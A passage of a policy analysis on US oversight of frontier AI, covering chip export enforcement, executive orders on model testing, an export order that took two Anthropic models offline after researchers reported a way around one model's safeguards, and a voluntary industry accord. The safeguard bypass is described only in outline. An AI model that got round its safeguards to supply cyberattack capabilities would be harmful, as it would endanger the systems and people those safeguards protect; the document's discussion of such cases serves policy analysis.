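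Congress could also raise the maximum fine. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its illegal shipments, which is the most the law allows. A company that expected BIS to catch fewer than one in three illegal shipments could still profit, even if it paid the maximum fine each time it was caught.

Enforcement is the hardest problem to solve by statute because the executive branch would still control it. The Trump administration left the Diffusion Rule unenforced for 18 months before repealing it. A statute is harder to ignore than a regulation, but a president can still do it. For most of 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market.

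Ending ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review would not help much with this. An exporter can show a court that a strict rule lost it sales, but almost nobody can show a specific injury from a rule that is too loose. More lawsuits would therefore mostly push BIS toward allowing sales.

A better design would let BIS tighten the limits immediately but require a vote in Congress to loosen them. BIS could keep closing gaps with the speed and technical skill it has shown, and companies and foreign governments would find it harder to bargain a control away. However, Congress might leave an outdated control in place for years, as it did with satellites.

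## Executive oversight of AI models without a new law

Congress gave the president broad power over chip exports, but it has never given any agency general power over AI models. Presidents who wanted to oversee frontier developers have had to use laws meant for other purposes or ask the companies to cooperate. Between October 2023 and September 2026, they tried mandatory reports, voluntary testing, an export order against one company, and a signed promise from six companies.

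### Biden's reporting order

An executive order directs federal agencies. It can bind a private company only if an existing law gives the agencies the power to do so. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied for that power on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the government demand information from companies to judge whether industry can meet the country's defense needs.

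Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the FRONTIER Act uses. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The reports had to cover the company's training plans, its protection of the model weights and the results of its safety tests.

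This duty was legally enforceable, since the Defense Production Act allows a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for willfully withholding required information. But it only required developers to report, so a developer could have released a model immediately after telling the department that the model had failed every safety test.

Critics objected that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software companies. The objection was fairly weak because Biden used the act to demand information, which it expressly allows. It would have been much stronger if he had used the act to block a model.

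President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. The reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months, and Trump did not need Congress or a court to end it.

### Voluntary testing and the order of June 2026

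The government's testing agreements with companies lasted longer. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can't make a company sign an agreement, and it can't stop a release if a test goes badly. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the agreements left out some frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish the results.

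The White House became more interested in testing in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organizations a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials then argued for months over whether the danger justified government reviews, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Earlier drafts of an executive order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model.

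Trump canceled a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on 21 May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he didn't want to put that lead at risk, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). On 2 June he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409.

David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised the president, got much of what he wanted. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites a person familiar with the talks who said Sacks secured the cut to 30 days and kept the program voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. He and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, also pushed for the language on licensing.

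The text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models."
2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
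3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of hospitals, banks or power grids, for example, can fix their systems before the public gets the model.

The 30-day window comes before the release to partners, though news reports often describe it as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January, and the public might not get it until April. Under a 90-day window, the government could have had it from 1 December 2026.

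The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would not be a covered model. By contrast, Biden's order applied to any model above its computing threshold.

Under the order's licensing clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause stops officials from using the order as the legal basis for a license, but not from using another law. A separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required a license for two new models.

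The voluntary program could still become hard to refuse. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) warned that the review window and the group of trusted partners could "harden into de facto compliance expectations." A developer that stayed out might worry about losing government contracts, or about what officials would do the next time its model caused alarm.

The administration has kept the program's terms secret, so it is hard to judge how demanding the program is. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

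The day before, groups as far apart politically as the Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity had asked Trump to release the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needed to see it to write it into law. There may be good reasons to keep the benchmark classified, since it could show attackers which capabilities matter most, but the case for keeping the rules for taking part secret seems much weaker.

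### The order that took two models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense. Anyone who bypassed all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had much of Mythos 5's ability to attack computer systems.

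Amazon researchers soon reported a way around some of the safeguards. By Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). On Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an export license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

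Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later sued over the order. Lutnick threatened criminal as well as civil penalties (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*). The order concerned foreigners, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

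Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **Emerging technology.** ECRA lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence.** An export regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

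The department had often sent such letters to chip companies, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model. Lawyers raised several objections.

One objection was that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the customer receives only answers. The Commerce Department had long advised that remote use was not an export, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over such use. The government could reply that some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein thought this reply plausible, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers.

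The military intelligence rule was poorly suited to a worldwide ban. It names particular countries, as noted in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, but Lutnick's order also applied to people such as a Canadian accountant or a Japanese student. The best defense of the order's worldwide scope is that a Chinese agent could easily pose as a customer from somewhere else, so a ban on a few countries might not have kept the models from them.

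The other ground had a procedural problem. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department whether it had completed the interagency review and public notice that ECRA requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). ECRA does mention informing a company that it needs a license as one kind of interim control. But if the department can skip the review whenever it informs a company by letter, the requirement does very little to constrain it.

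The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. Sacks said it enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon." Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called it a narrow method that had revealed only minor flaws. The company later reported that several older models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result. The government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check either account.

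Some observers suspected that the June order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control rival models with similar cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith, because Mythos may have been more dangerous than its rivals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described Mythos as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. But without a published standard, nobody could tell whether the government was treating Anthropic like other companies.

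### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

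In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give officials expanded access to major new models and their safeguards before release, notify them quickly of serious weaknesses, provide computing power for government research, and help with a common industry standard.

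The administration had therefore used a mandatory order to get much of what it could only request under Executive Order 14409. Other companies seem to have come under pressure too. According to Mayer Brown, another developer announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this cooperation did not protect the company. The voluntary tests also did not settle whether the model was safe enough to release. Such tests are of limited use to the company or the government unless someone has defined in advance what counts as passing.

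No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could send a similar letter to another company at any time. In November it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips, which suggests that it now interprets its power over remote access more broadly.

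In its June statement, Anthropic agreed that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Rozenshtein also thought Congress would have to write proper standards if the government was going to switch models on and off.

### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has even less legal force than the June executive order, which at least gave agencies instructions. Trump signed it on 29 September with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. Infosecurity Magazine lists its four commitments. Each company should:

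- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them as well
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and make sure that someone fixes any problems

The accord has no deadlines or penalties. It also has no common testing method or government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other." Rugaber and colleagues reported that he planned to name someone to oversee it and a committee of about ten people to watch over "the whole enterprise." Neither would have legal power over the companies without a new law.

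The accord also limits auditors to checking whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," so a company with weak controls could pass if those controls worked as designed. The FRONTIER Act's annual auditors would have much the same limitation, though its licensed verifiers would not.

Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. The accord could still be useful if it got less careful companies to catch up, or made boards responsible for problems that managers would rather ignore. The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that advertised audits it had never commissioned, but a company that openly left the accord would be much harder to punish.

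The signatories disagreed about what came next. Amodei called the accord "a start," while Sacks presented it as proof that companies were already "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows both readings because it leaves open the possibility of making its commitments law.

### If a developer refuses a test

Northlight, the invented company from the earlier example of the FRONTIER Act's fines, has trained a model with 1.3×10²⁶ operations. Suppose the model is very good at finding software flaws, and Northlight won't let outsiders test it before release.

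| Instrument | Could officials require an outside test? | Could they stop the release? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | No, but Northlight had to report the results of its own tests | No | A fine or prison for willfully withholding a report |
| CAISI agreement | No | No | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | None |
| Export order like the one of June 2026 | Only indirectly, as a condition for a license | Yes for foreign users, and perhaps for everyone in practice | Civil and criminal penalties for ignoring the order |
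| September 2026 accord | No, though a signatory promises to hire an outside evaluator | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Perhaps, through minimum requirements for risk frameworks | Yes, if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Fines, with up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

Under current law, officials could ask Northlight to reconsider, refuse to buy its products, or send it an export order. They would have no intermediate option, such as a modest fine for skipping a test. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warned in June that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have no tool except one-off private orders.

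An export order would also have gaps. If Northlight could verify its customers' nationalities, it could keep selling to Americans. And if it published the model's weights for anyone to download, it could argue that published software is exempt from export controls.

The FRONTIER Act would give officials more options. The new Under Secretary of Commerce could make outside tests part of the minimum requirements for Northlight's risk framework, though the bill doesn't clearly require a government test before every release. Refusing a test would not by itself justify an emergency order, because the Secretary of Commerce would need adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Such evidence is hard to get for a model that no outsider has tested.

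The Hawley-Blumenthal bill handles this case better because it would bar Northlight from releasing the model without taking part in federal testing. A drafter mainly worried about developers refusing tests could add that rule to the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act would also have changed the dispute over Fable 5, because Lutnick would probably have had to use its emergency procedure, which normally gives a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If Anthropic's account of the technique was right, he would probably have struggled to show an imminent catastrophic risk. But a provisional order could last 45 days, so the bill would not have guaranteed Fable 5's return any sooner than the 18 days it took. Lutnick might also have tried to avoid the procedure by arguing that his concern was foreign spying, not a catastrophe.

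### Does executive action replace legislation?

Political scientist William Howell explained in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) why presidents can change policy without winning votes in Congress. A president can act first by issuing an order, and Congress then has to pass a law to undo it, usually over a veto. The divisions that keep Congress from making its own policy therefore also keep it from reversing the president's. Howell found that presidents issued more significant orders when the majority party in Congress was small and divided.

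He also described a situation in which Congress is about to pass a sweeping law that the president dislikes. The president can then issue a milder policy, and some members will decide that the law is no longer worth the trouble.

An executive order can prevent the passage of a bill that would otherwise have become law. Suppose federal AI safety duties are scored from 0 (none) to 100 (very strict), and current policy is at 0. A bill would set policy at 60, and its fate depends on one senator whose ideal is 35. The senator supports the bill because it is 25 points from that ideal, while current policy is 35 points away. If the president first issues an order that sets policy at 20, current policy is only 15 points from the senator's ideal, so the senator votes against the bill and it fails.

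Now suppose the senator's ideal is 20. The bill is 40 points away and existing policy is 20 points away, so the bill would fail even without the order. The same order would move policy from 0 to 20, but it would not have prevented a law from passing. Whether executive action replaced legislation therefore depends mostly on whether a bill had enough votes before the president acted.

Executive action could also provoke Congress to act, either by going further than members will accept or by failing to do something they care about. The dates give some evidence about each possibility.

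| Date | Executive action | What happened in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden requires reports from developers | Thune and Klobuchar introduce their AI bill 16 days later; a committee approves it in July 2024 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's order | Republicans try to block state AI laws; Hawley and Blumenthal propose federal testing in September |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump agrees to H200 sales to China | A House committee approves the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 on 21 January |
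| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Obernolte and Trahan release their draft two days later |
| 12 June 2026 | Lutnick restricts Anthropic's models | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act 41 days later |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the accord | No frontier safety law passes before the election; Cantwell and Trahan publish new proposals in October and November |

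The explanation that executive action filled a gap left by Congress fits the frontier models best. No safety bill appears to have had 60 Senate votes before any of these actions, so there was no law for an order to replace. Congress didn't reverse the president's policies either. A new president ended Biden's reporting duty, and negotiations between Anthropic and the Commerce Department ended the June order. As Howell's theory would predict, members of Congress sent letters and asked questions but passed no law to confirm or limit the executive branch's actions.

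Executive action may relieve pressure on Congress to legislate, and events in September 2026 offer some evidence of this. The administration was already testing AI models, which gave senators a reason to postpone the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Trump then signed an accord on AI standards with AI leaders, and Johnson praised it as a set of voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This looks like the kind of milder policy that Howell described. But senators had not been close to a deal beforehand, so the accord may have made an existing delay more comfortable.

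If executive action had been holding back a law, the end of Biden's order should have increased demand for one. Instead, House Republicans spent the first half of 2025 trying to block state laws, and Hawley and Blumenthal did not introduce their bill until eight months after the repeal. But the election that let Trump repeal the order also gave control of Congress to a party with less interest in replacing it, which weakens the evidence that executive action had not been holding back a law.

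Executive action can provoke Congress to act, most clearly on chips. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the same month that Trump agreed to the H200 sales, and his committee approved it about a week after the Commerce Department put the new policy into effect. Trump's decision gave members something specific to oppose, and the bill targeted it directly.

The evidence is less direct for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure addresses several complaints about the order to Anthropic, including the lack of notice, a hearing and a published standard. Summaries of the June draft's main provisions don't mention a comparable procedure. The sponsors may have added it because of the Anthropic dispute, but they may have wanted an emergency power anyway. The June draft can't have been a reaction to Executive Order 14409, because Obernolte had already spent months looking for a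 Democratic partner and the bill was too broad to have been written in the two days after the order.

All these comparisons are difficult mainly because presidents and members of Congress were responding to the same events. Mythos alarmed the White House and Congress in the same spring, and the hacking incidents that led to the accord also led to new bills. An order and a bill that appear in the same month may share a cause without either affecting the other.

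Executive action could affect the content of a law more than its chances of passing. The accord has already given sponsors a set of commitments that Trump and six companies accepted. If the White House published the testing framework, members could also see which tests developers already tolerate.
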